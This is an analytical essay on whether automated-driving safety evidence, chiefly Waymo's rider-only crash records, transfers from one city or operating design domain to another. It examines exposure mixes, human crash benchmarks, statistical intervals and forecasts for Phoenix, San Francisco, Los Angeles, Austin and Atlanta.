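# Whether Safety Evidence from One Operating Area Transfers to a New One

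## Operating areas, safety evidence and what it means to transfer it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within its stated conditions. The ADS with the largest published record belongs to Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in American cities. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including 92.1 million in Phoenix. Waymo reports far fewer crashes over those miles than for human drivers in the same places. What can a regulator in San Francisco infer from the Phoenix miles, and what can anyone infer from them about driving in Denver in January?

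San Francisco now has a large record of its own (82.4 million miles for the Bay Area), so the Phoenix miles are useful there mostly for checking what one would have predicted before that record existed. Denver has no comparable record. In July, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* that Waymo was about to take the human supervisors out of its Denver cars. In September, Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that public rides were opening there. No driverless Waymo had yet operated in Denver in January. Waymo notes that the cities in its published comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash data nor the human data it uses for comparison include driving in snow.

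Many cities are in a position similar to Denver's. On 3 November 2026, the Los Angeles Times counted 15 American cities with Waymo's robotaxis in *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Later that month, WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), citing CNN, gave 13 operating areas, and in early December Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) gave 15 markets. Perhaps the outlets draw the lines between neighbouring areas differently. Waymo's mileage table lists five. Outside the United States, Baidu's Apollo Go service had a "footprint" of 30 cities by October, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*, though that figure seems to include places such as London and Hong Kong where the company was still testing.

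### What goes into a safety record

An ADS is designed to work only within its operational design domain (ODD), which covers particular places, roads, weather and hours. The usual definition comes from SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) makes it more exact. It describes a vehicle's operating conditions by a list of attributes, such as road type, presence of pedestrians and speed, each with its possible values. The ODD is the set of combinations of these values in which the system can operate safely, and a specification defines that set with statements about the attributes. In Shakeri's example, the statements are motorways only, no pedestrians and speeds up to 60 km/h. On this view, "Phoenix" stands for a set of attribute values, many but not all of which occur in other cities.

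An operating area can also shrink. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways after they drove into active construction zones. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in all five markets that had them, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so its Phoenix figures provide no evidence about freeway safety, even in Phoenix.

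Rider-only miles are miles on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle, with or without passengers. Miles with a specialist behind the wheel are excluded because the specialist may prevent crashes that researchers want to observe.

A crash rate is the number of crashed vehicles of a stated severity per million miles driven. The rate counts vehicles because a fleet logs only its own cars and miles, and a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. According to Waymo, the national figures for 2022 were 5.93 million police-reported crashes, 10.53 million vehicles in those crashes and 3.2 trillion miles driven. That makes 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so comparing a fleet's vehicle rate with the 1.9 would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is. Severity matters because ADS operators must report even trivial contact, whereas drivers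 do not report most minor crashes to the police. Comparisons therefore tend to use crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

The human benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers for a stated area, road type and severity. Waymo calculates its benchmarks from state crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways, raises the injury crash figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, and gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most. The rate ratio is the ADS crash rate divided by the benchmark, so a ratio of 0.2 means a crash rate 80% below the benchmark.

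### The exposure mix

An overall crash rate is an average, and the place supplies the weights. Sort all driving into conditions: dry road by day, rain at night, unprotected left turns and so on. Write p for the share of driving that falls in a condition and r for the crash rate within it. Then the overall rate R is

R = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

The shares add up to one and together form the exposure mix. The identity is arithmetic and holds for any ADS and any population of human drivers, as long as the conditions do not overlap and leave nothing out. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to the ODD by treating it as a distribution over properties of the world, so that how often a condition occurs matters as much as whether it can occur. It then multiplies exposure by severity to get risk. R above is for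 one severity at a time.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, the source area, where the evidence was gathered, has only two conditions, dry road and rain. The ADS has 0.5 crashes per million miles on dry road and 2.0 in rain. The target area, which someone wants to make a claim about, can differ from the source area in three ways.

| Area | Dry: share, rate | Rain: share, rate | Snow: share, rate | Overall rate |
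|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source area | 90%, 0.5 | 10%, 2.0 | none | 0.65 |
| Target, covariate shift | 60%, 0.5 | 40%, 2.0 | none | 1.10 |
| Target, conditional shift | 90%, 0.5 | 10%, 4.0 | none | 0.85 |
| Target, support gap | 80%, 0.5 | 10%, 2.0 | 10%, unknown | 0.60 + 0.1 × snow rate |

In a covariate shift, the mix of conditions changes but the crash rate within each condition stays the same. The ADS drives as well as before, yet its overall crash rate rises by 69%. This is the easiest of the three shifts to handle, because anyone who knows the two rates from the source area and the rainfall of the target area can calculate the new overall rate of 1.10 before any car drives there.

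In a conditional shift, the crash rate within a condition changes. For example, drivers in the target area might brake later on wet roads, doubling the ADS's crash rate in rain. This change can't be measured with rainfall statistics or more miles in the source area. It requires evidence about how driving in rain differs in the target area.

A support gap is a condition that occurs in the target area but never occurred in the source area. If the ADS handles snow as well as rain, the overall rate is 0.80. If it does ten times worse in snow, the rate is 2.60, and there is no evidence in the source record for choosing between the two figures. Gaps can also involve road users. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which are missing from many data sets used to train perception networks, so a network would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian.

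The distinction between covariate and conditional shift is less firm than the table suggests. Suppose that rain in the source area is 90% drizzle, with 1.0 crashes per million miles, and 10% downpour, with 11.0. The average is 2.0. In a target area where downpours make up 30% of the rain, the average is 4.0, even though the ADS performs the same in each kind of rain. These are the averages in the table, but the apparent conditional shift is a covariate shift among conditions that the analyst grouped together. Finer categories would have revealed this. But Abrecht and colleagues argue that nobody can specify an ODD in unlimited detail, and finer categories also leave fewer crashes in each, which makes every rate harder to estimate.

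Operators also change the system itself between one area and the next. In May 2026 Waymo introduced a new vehicle, the Ojai, which the Los Angeles Times describes as better equipped for extreme weather. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reports that by August it was open to every rider in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo started in Las Vegas with its sixth-generation system in the Ojai, according to KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*. The crash record to June 2026 must therefore consist mostly of miles in older vehicles. Shakeri would say that a change of sensors also changes the ODD. In the identity, each r now depends on the version of the system as well as on the condition. A better sensor could narrow the snow gap, but a new release could introduce a new fault.

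Waymo pools all its releases in one record. It argues that smaller slices have less statistical power, and that researchers who evaluated automatic emergency braking pooled several manufacturers in the same way. Pooling is reasonable for estimating the average effect so far, which is Waymo's stated aim; the company assesses the safety of a new release separately, through its internal approval process. But pooling cannot separate the effects of the city and the vehicle in Las Vegas, where both were new. If the crash rate there turns out different, the crash counts from Las Vegas alone will not show whether the city or the vehicle was responsible.

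### Why analysts treat crash counts as Poisson

Each mile that a fleet drives carries a tiny chance of a crash, and what happens on one mile has almost no bearing on the next. Under those assumptions, the number of crashes in m million miles, at a true rate r, follows a Poisson distribution with mean rm, and the probability of exactly k crashes is e^(−rm)(rm)^k / k!. The variance equals the mean, so when the expected count is 34, the actual count typically varies by about 6 either way. The model still holds when driving conditions are mixed, because the sum of independent Poisson counts is itself Poisson, with mean m(p₁r₁ + p₂r₂) in the dry-and-rain example. But it understates the variation when a single cause can produce several crashes. Kelety reports that three driverless Waymos drove into one construction zone on 5 November 2026. According to the company, no collision or injury followed,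 but had all three crashed, a single cause would have added three crashes to the count.

Waymo gives an example of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the true rate at which 34 or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 34 or fewer would. The interval is 0.33 to 0.67, far below the example's human benchmark of 1.65. With 3 crashes in 6 million miles, the estimate is almost the same, at 0.50, but the interval runs from 0.10 to 1.46, so the fleet's crash rate could be about a sixteenth of the benchmark or only slightly below it. More data on human drivers would not fix this, because Waymo shows that the interval for the comparison barely changes once the benchmark rests on more than 100 million miles. The 95% means that, over the long run, at least 95 in 100 intervals built this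 way contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the crash count, so even a very narrow one from Phoenix makes no allowance for a wetter city, drivers who brake later, or snow.

### Three claims that might transfer

Saying that a safety record "transfers" can mean different things. The most literal meaning is that the ADS's absolute crash rate, in crashes per million miles, will be about the same in the target area as it was in the source area. By the identity, this holds if the mix and every rate within it stay the same, and otherwise only if the changes happen to cancel.

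Transferring the rate ratio means claiming that the ADS will crash at the same fraction of the local human rate in the new area. This is attractive because local drivers face the same rain and junctions as the ADS, so the benchmark accounts for part of the difference between places. But the ratio is certain to hold under a covariate shift only if the ADS beats human drivers by the same factor in every condition, and Waymo's own breakdown by crash type is evidence against that. Across its five areas combined, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, while front-to-rear injury crashes were 48% below. A city where front-to-rear crashes make up more of the human total would have a worse ratio even if the ADS drove the same way.

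Assuming that a crash rate transfers can lead to a very different expectation from assuming that its ratio to the human benchmark does. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo's rate in Phoenix is 0.56 per million miles and its ratio is 0.29. The human benchmark in San Francisco is 6.71, so the expected rate there is 0.56 if the rate transfers and about 1.9 if the ratio does. The actual rate is 0.67, much closer to the first figure. However, the two cities' records cover overlapping years, and a comparison after the fact is a weaker test than a forecast.

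The remaining claim is about the process that approved the release. Waymo checks a new configuration against acceptance criteria before deploying it, and supports the decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Waymo describes its crash record as validation of that process after the fact, and says each good result builds confidence that the process will produce similar results in new areas.

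Of the three claims, only the one about the approval process could support driverless operation in Denver in January before any driverless miles in snow, because the process can include snow tests, while a crash rate from Phoenix has no data on snow. Its weakness is the small number of trials. Every mile adds evidence to a crash rate, but confidence in a process grows only when someone later observes the outcome of an approval, and Waymo has published comparisons for five areas. Even if all five count as successes and, generously, as independent, five successes in five trials are still compatible, at the 95% level, with a process that succeeds about half the time. Waymo would fairly answer that an approval also rests on direct tests of the release in question. In that case the confidence comes largely from those tests, and anyone judging Denver needs to know what they covered.

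## How crash risk differs by place, road and time of day

Applying a rate ratio from one city to another requires a human crash rate for both cities, and those rates can differ by a factor of three or more. Waymo publishes a human benchmark for each of its five areas, measured in crashed vehicles per million miles on surface streets. Its own data run to June 2026.

| City | Any reported injury | Airbag in any vehicle | Serious injury or worse |
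|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.32 | 0.10 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.23 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.32 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 2.77 | 0.22 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.93 | 0.39 |

Per mile, a driver in San Francisco is 3.4 times as likely as one in Phoenix to be in a crash that injures someone. But the order of the cities depends on crash severity. Austin has half of San Francisco's injury crash rate but a higher rate of crashes that set off an airbag. San Francisco's slow traffic and many pedestrians and cyclists may be part of the reason, since a car that hits a cyclist at 15 mph can injure them without setting off an airbag.

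Waymo also quotes a single injury benchmark of 3.77 for all five areas, which is the average of their rates weighted by Waymo's miles. San Francisco has 30% of those miles but accounts for 54% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had over the total distance. If the fleet grew mainly in Phoenix, the benchmark would fall even if human crash rates stayed the same in every area.

### Weighting a county by where the fleet drives

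The extra weight that Waymo gives to the streets where its cars drive most comes from a method that five of its researchers set out in 2024. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, began by dividing the map into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. For each cell they counted the human-driven vehicles in police crash reports for 2022. They estimated human miles by multiplying the length of each road segment by its average daily traffic, and split a segment that crossed several cells in proportion to its length. Dividing crashes by miles gave a human rate for each cell. They then averaged the cell rates, weighting each by the share of Waymo's rider-only miles that fell in the cell:

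adjusted benchmark = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₙλₙ

Here λ is the human crash rate in a cell and w is the fleet's share of miles there. Applying the exposure-mix identity to these values estimates how often human drivers would crash if they spread their miles across the county as the fleet does.

Suppose a county has two cells (the numbers are invented).

| Cell | Human miles | Crashed vehicles | Human rate per million miles | Share of human miles | Share of fleet miles |
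|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 10 million | 80 | 8.0 | 10% | 25% |
| Residential | 90 million | 180 | 2.0 | 90% | 75% |

The unadjusted county rate is 260 crashed vehicles over 100 million miles, or 2.6 per million miles. The adjusted benchmark is 0.25 × 8.0 + 0.75 × 2.0 = 3.5 per million miles, which is 1.35 times the county rate. A fleet with 1.3 crashed vehicles per million miles would have a rate ratio of 0.50 against the county rate and 0.37 against the adjusted benchmark.

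Over 21.9 million rider-only miles to June 2024, Chen and colleagues found that adjustment raised the injury benchmark by a factor of 1.38 in San Francisco, 1.34 in Los Angeles and 1.19 in Phoenix. For serious injuries, the factors were 1.47, 0.99 and 1.20. There were too few fatal crashes to tell whether adjustment changed the benchmark for them. Waymo (2025) publishes the human crashes, human miles and fleet miles for every cell, so outsiders can redo the calculation.

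The adjustment also changes as a service grows. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with fewer crashes than the rest of the city, and the factor for police-reported crashes was then below 1. It rose as the service reached the north-east of the city and later levelled off. Around Phoenix, an early fleet of minivans that served only the suburb of Chandler had a factor of 1.01, while the later Jaguars, which also served downtown, had 1.14. An operator that opens in a quiet suburb and later adds the centre therefore needs two benchmarks for the same city. Before launch there are no fleet miles, so anyone who wants an adjusted benchmark for a target area has to guess where riders will want to go.

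Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that human drivers in the same map cell can still differ in unmeasured ways that affect crashes. They would have preferred smaller cells, but police reports give imprecise locations for some crashes, and the road-by-road traffic data leave out local streets. Larger cells tend to bring the adjusted figure closer to the unadjusted one, so the true effect of place may be larger than they found.

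### Why the Insurance Institute gets 1.27 for San Francisco

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives human-driver injury rates for four of the same cities: 1.33 for Phoenix, 1.73 for Los Angeles, 1.42 for Austin and 1.27 for San Francisco. The paper comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. San Francisco has the lowest rate of the four here but the highest on Waymo's figures. If the ratio of the ADS's injury rate to the human rate were the same in San Francisco as in Phoenix, the ADS's rate would more than triple between the two cities on Waymo's benchmarks and fall by about 5% on the Institute's.

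Most of the disagreement comes from definitions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the human crash rate by 47%. Teoh and colleagues leave the human count alone and instead read the narrative of each automated driving system (ADS) incident, setting aside those that a reasonable person would not have reported. Either method is defensible, but it makes no sense to compare an ADS count from one with a human benchmark from the other.

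Waymo applies the same 47% correction everywhere, so it cannot change the ranking of cities. The correction could mislead if drivers in one place report less often than drivers in another, and Waymo acknowledges evidence that reporting varies by locality. For example, if 45% of injury crashes went unreported in a target area, a benchmark built with the national estimate would be 19% too low there. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no correction, and Waymo says no estimate of underreporting exists for airbag crashes. Crashes that only damage property are even harder to compare. Teoh and colleagues report that the damage threshold for a police report during the study period was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California and Texas, and that some Californian police agencies send the state only some of their damage-only crashes, or none.

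Taking both of Waymo's adjustments out of the San Francisco figure (6.71 ÷ 1.38 × 0.68) leaves about 3.3, which is still 2.6 times the Institute's rate. Most of the remaining gap arises because the two rates cover different areas. Waymo starts from San Francisco County, which is just the city, while Teoh and colleagues use the Census Bureau's urbanised area, which also includes Oakland and other places around the bay. For all police-reported crashes in 2022, before either adjustment, Chen and colleagues give a rate of 5.86 for the county, and Teoh and colleagues give 2.55 for the urbanised area. For Phoenix the two rates are close, at 4.31 and 4.21, presumably because most of the county's traffic is inside the urbanised area.

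This accounting is rough. The factor of 1.38 dates from June 2024, and the fleet has spread since. Applying the same steps to Los Angeles lowers Waymo's figure to about 1.3, well below the Institute's 1.73.

Some of the noise in crash rates comes from the mileage estimates. Between 2023 and 2024, the official estimate of surface-street miles rose by 29% in the San Francisco urbanised area and fell by 18% in Phoenix. Injury crashes hardly changed, so the injury crash rate for human drivers fell from 1.39 to 1.09 in San Francisco and rose from 1.32 to 1.61 in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in how the states report, and say their conclusions held up when they tested for it.

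For a fleet that drove only within San Francisco, the county is a better match than the urbanised area, and Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that Waymo's operating area lay roughly within the county during their study. They chose urbanised areas because the boundaries are standard and the federal mileage tables already use them. This helps for a city where no fleet has driven yet, because anyone can work out the urbanised-area rate in advance, though that rate may describe the suburbs better than the streets where the service will open.

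### Crashes without miles

If finer cells improve the benchmark, separate human crash rates for night, wet roads and each speed limit might improve it too. Crashes are easy to count by condition because police reports record the light and the road surface, and usually the speed limit. But calculating a rate also requires the number of miles people drive in each condition, and nobody logs those.

Teoh and colleagues report that 27% of human crashes on surface streets happened in the dark. The crash rate at night would be about twice the daytime rate if people do 15% of their driving in the dark, but the two rates would be equal if they do 27%. The crash records are consistent with either case. Waymo's cars had 41% of their crashes in the dark, which may mean only that they do more of their driving then. They also had 48% of their crashes on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with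 8% for human drivers, but without mileage for those roads, this difference doesn't show who drives more safely on them.

The gap comes from how American agencies estimate mileage. They count traffic on stretches of road, turn the counts into a daily average for the year and multiply by the length of the road. An annual average cannot separate night from day or rain from dry weather. Many roads also lack traffic counts. California estimates traffic on minor and local roads with a model based on fuel consumption, and Arizona adjusts its estimates using past travel patterns and population growth. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) joined 2.9 million crashes to Ohio's 408,304 road segments and found measured traffic on only 31% of them, with nearly complete coverage of major roads and very little of local ones.

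The Ohio study also estimated that doubling the traffic on a road segment went with 40% to 62% more crashes, depending on the class of road, so crashes per mile driven fell as roads got busier. If the same held between cities, a city with twice the traffic on identical streets would have a human benchmark 19% to 30% lower. Urban segments had about 65% more crashes than rural ones with the same traffic and similar design. Crash rates per mile driven therefore depend on both traffic volume and the type of street, and a target area can differ in both.

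Some useful categories have no mileage data. Human benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers, so a city with more drunk driving has a higher benchmark, and the same ADS would look better there. Waymo says a benchmark for unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but building one for a city would require an estimate of the miles people drive there while impaired.

Mileage data are also missing for nearly every ADS company except Waymo, because the federal government requires operators to report crashes but not miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. The method works for any operator that files reports, but it cannot show whether the operator crashes often. The share of rear-end crashes, for example, can rise just because other types became less common.

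### Late-night driving

Researchers have made the most progress on time of day, because they found other sources of mileage. Chen and colleagues used a county transport authority's estimate of traffic by hour in San Francisco in 2016. Waymo drove 40.5% of its miles there between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for human drivers. Human crashes that set off an airbag were 52% more frequent per mile in those hours than over the whole day, and 48% less frequent in the morning commute, when Waymo drove relatively little. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's hours raised the benchmark by 16% for airbag crashes and 5% for injury crashes, a smaller effect than place had. The mileage figures did not separate freeways from surface streets, and crash rates probably vary considerably within the long evening window.

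*Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) combined 2023 crash and mileage records for the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with traffic volumes from Inrix, a traffic-data company. Human crash rates peaked between midnight and 4 a.m., at 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times at weekends. Describing the results, Waymo (2026) says its fleet drives about four times as large a share of its miles overnight as the average human driver does.

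The Inrix study weighted the human benchmark by place and time together, which raised it by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71. Chen and colleagues had treated the two separately and warned that they probably interact. Joint weighting is the Inrix study's main advance, but the study covers only four areas and, like all the work on Waymo's benchmarks so far, comes from Waymo's own staff.

The benchmarks in Waymo's public table still use annual average traffic and do not adjust for time of day. They are probably too low for a fleet that operates at night, which makes Waymo's comparison with human drivers somewhat conservative. For a service that carried mostly commuters, the same benchmarks would overstate human risk, because human drivers crash less in the morning.

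### Freeways

Freeways are easier to account for, because federal mileage tables break miles down by class of road. Waymo and Teoh and colleagues use this breakdown to exclude freeways from both the crash counts and the mileage. When a crash record lacked the road type, Teoh and colleagues had to judge it from the road's name. Any freeway crash they missed would raise the surface-street crash rate, because the freeway miles had been removed. By their count, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on the roads they excluded.

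A target area with freeway service needs its own freeway benchmark. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) provides separate ones for several urban areas, using public police and mileage data. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) covers fatal crashes in the country's 50 most populous urban areas, by crash type, road class and time. A human benchmark for fatal crashes therefore already exists in many cities where no driverless car has yet carried a passenger.

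## What robotaxi crash records show across five cities

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that every operator of automated driving systems must file with NHTSA. It counts crashes regardless of fault, but leaves out those in which its car was waiting in a legal parking space or may have contributed without any contact, because police records also leave out such vehicles. These are Waymo's results to June 2026 for crashes with any reported injury. The crash counts here are the published rates multiplied by the miles driven.

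| City | Rider-only miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Rate per million miles | Human benchmark | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.10 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.35 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0.16 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0.13 |

Waymo's cars had a lower injury crash rate than human drivers in all five cities, and their rate varied much less from city to city. The highest human benchmark is 3.4 times the lowest, while Waymo's highest rate is 1.7 times its lowest. If Waymo's true rate were 0.67 in every city, chance alone would scatter the five counts at least this widely about 18% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with a single Waymo rate for all five cities, but not with a single ratio of Waymo's rate to the human benchmark. If that ratio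 were 0.18 everywhere, Waymo would have had about 99 injury crashes in San Francisco and 30 in Los Angeles, instead of 55 and 58. Waymo's rates vary even less for crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, from 0.23 in Atlanta to 0.32 in San Francisco, against human benchmarks from 1.23 to 2.77.

The types of crash may explain this. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 that human drivers would have had over the same miles. Front-to-rear crashes make up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. In the Insurance Institute's data, Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which another vehicle hit the back of a driverless Waymo and two in which the Waymo hit the other vehicle. Dangerous intersections in a city would then raise the human benchmark much more than Waymo's rate. The charts Waymo displays combine the five cities, so testing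 this would mean analyzing its downloadable files.

### The Insurance Institute's count

Teoh and colleagues took their mileage figures from Waymo but decided for themselves which crashes to count. They began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two whose narratives were too incomplete to judge. The three researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported 80 of the remaining 736 to the police and might have reported another 79, and they counted both groups. Of those 159 crashes, 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

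| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

These rates cover all police-reportable crashes, with or without injury, so they are higher than the injury rates in Waymo's table.

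The result depends on the maybes, which make up 39 of the 64 Waymo crashes. Without them, the fleet's rate would be 88% below the human rate instead of 68%. As a check, the paper reports signs of police involvement in the federal data for 68% of the yes cases, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the incidents set aside, and concludes that its count was probably too high, if anything. The arithmetic doesn't clearly support that, because 16% of the 577 incidents set aside is about 92, while only about 72 of the counted incidents had no sign of police. Counting only the incidents with signs of police involvement, including those set aside, would raise the total by about an eighth. If Waymo's share rose in proportion, its rate would still be about 64% below the human rate.

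San Francisco is Waymo's best city by the company's own rate ratio, but the weakest of the three larger cities in the Institute's table. Most of the difference comes from the human crash rate, which the Institute calculates for an urbanised area that covers much more than the city. Dividing the Institute's Waymo rate of 1.56 by 5.86, the 2022 police-reported rate that Chen and colleagues give for San Francisco County, produces a ratio of 0.27, close to the 0.24 for Phoenix.

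Empty cars make the injury figures harder to interpret. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos, and 25 of those 31 crashes caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people on board. A fleet's injury rate therefore depends partly on how much it drives empty, and a new service with few riders might drive empty more. Waymo responds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes are 82% below the benchmark, the same reduction as for injury crashes.

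### Insurance claims

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Di Lillo and colleagues compared third-party liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers, adjusting for the zip codes where the cars drove. Other people make these claims for damage or injury. NBC Bay Area reported that Waymo faced nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin to July 2024. According to Waymo, it had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving 2018 to 2021 models, which have better safety equipment.

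The comparison with newer cars matters for transfer because cities differ in how old their cars are, and a benchmark covering cars of all ages mixes that difference with how well people drive. But insurance claims reveal little about individual cities. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) criticizes an earlier Swiss Re study for combining results from Phoenix and San Francisco, which hid any differences between two very different cities, and notes that the study had to estimate how far the insured human drivers drove. The later study's two injury claims across four cities are too few to rank the cities or to detect one with a poor safety record.

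### Predicting each city from Phoenix

The backward test that compared San Francisco with Phoenix also applies to the other later cities. One forecast again uses Phoenix's injury crash rate of 0.56 unchanged, and the other multiplies Phoenix's rate ratio of 0.29 by the local human benchmark.

| City | Forecast if the rate transfers | Forecast if the ratio transfers | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.56 | 1.94 | 0.67 |
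| Los Angeles | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Atlanta | 0.56 | 1.86 | 0.81 |

Phoenix's plain rate is closer to the observed rate in San Francisco, Austin and Atlanta, and the ratio is closer in Los Angeles. Airbag crashes follow the same pattern. Phoenix's rate of 0.30 is near the observed rates of 0.32 in San Francisco, 0.24 in Austin and 0.23 in Atlanta, while the ratio predicts 0.44, 0.53 and 0.64. In Los Angeles, the ratio predicts 0.28, which matches the observed rate.

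Waymo had 131 injury crashes in the four later cities, compared with forecasts of about 101 from the plain rate and about 244 from the ratio. The ratio was less accurate overall, but its forecasts were too high in three of the four cities. The plain rate's forecasts were too low in three, including Los Angeles, where it predicted 38 injury crashes and there were 58. A regulator who cares more about unexpected injuries than about delay could reasonably choose the ratio despite its larger error.

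These forecasts are retrospective because they use cumulative records, and much of the Phoenix mileage came after the other cities had opened. When Waymo began driving without anyone behind the wheel in San Francisco in 2022, it had driven about 0.4 million driverless miles in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues count one police-reportable crash in Phoenix in 2021, and one crash in 0.328 million miles is consistent with any true rate from about 0.1 to 17 per million. With a range that wide, a forecast for San Francisco at that date would have been nearly useless under either method.

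The size of the ratio's error also depends on whose benchmark one uses. With the Institute's human injury rates, Phoenix's ratio predicts 0.24 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco, and its plain rate predicts 0.25. The observed rate was 0.31. The two forecasts agree because the Institute's human rates for the two cities are similar. The plain rate has the practical advantage of needing no benchmark, so disputes over benchmarks don't affect it.

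### Two crashes in Austin

The Institute's one unfavourable result shows how little a new city's first crash record may mean. Teoh and colleagues found two police-reportable crashes in 555,000 driverless miles in Austin, or 3.60 per million, compared with 3.48 for human drivers. They give the difference as 3%, while the IIHS press release *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 4%, apparently because of rounding. Human drivers would have had 1.93 crashes over that distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate, and with one more it would have been 55% above it. The 95% interval for Waymo's true rate runs from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, which extends from far below the human rate to far above it.

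All of the sources describe the sample as small. Still, Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* calls Austin "the exception", and a city council might easily remember that and forget the two crashes.

Waymo's Austin fleet had covered 3.22 million miles by June 2025, according to EVMagz, and 21.1 million a year later. Over the full period it had 11 injury crashes, compared with about 68 implied by the human benchmark. The interval for its rate is 0.26 to 0.93 injury crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 3.25. The earlier figure counted police-reportable crashes, so the new figures don't strictly correct it, but they show no sign that the ADS performs unusually badly in Austin.

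Eleven crashes are too few to give a stable rate. Waymo reported 0.70 injury crashes per million miles for Austin in March 2026. Three months later the rate was 0.52, because the fleet had driven another 5.3 million miles with no injury crash added to the count. At the earlier rate, the chance of adding none over that distance would be about 1 in 40. The drop may be due to luck, a real improvement, or the later reclassification of a crash.

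### Whether the first months are worse

Robotaxis could be less safe at first in a new city, while the company is still learning its unusual junctions and local drivers are still getting used to the cars. Waymo's published comparisons are poorly suited to detecting this because they start only after its cars have driven enough miles in a city. According to its release notes, Waymo left Atlanta and Mountain View, California, out of the March 2025 comparisons and the combined figure because of their limited mileage (Waymo, 2025). By then, it had reported no crashes in Atlanta and two in Mountain View, both with property damage only. Waymo first published a comparison for Atlanta in June 2026, after 5.4 million miles there.

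The Institute's yearly figures, which go back further, show that driverless Waymos drove 765,000 miles in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin in the calendar years when they began operating there. They had two police-reportable crashes, both in Austin. That is 2.6 per million miles, twice the rate for the whole study. At the study's average rate, two or more crashes would occur over that distance about a quarter of the time. There is too little data to tell whether the opening months were twice as dangerous as the later ones or no more dangerous.

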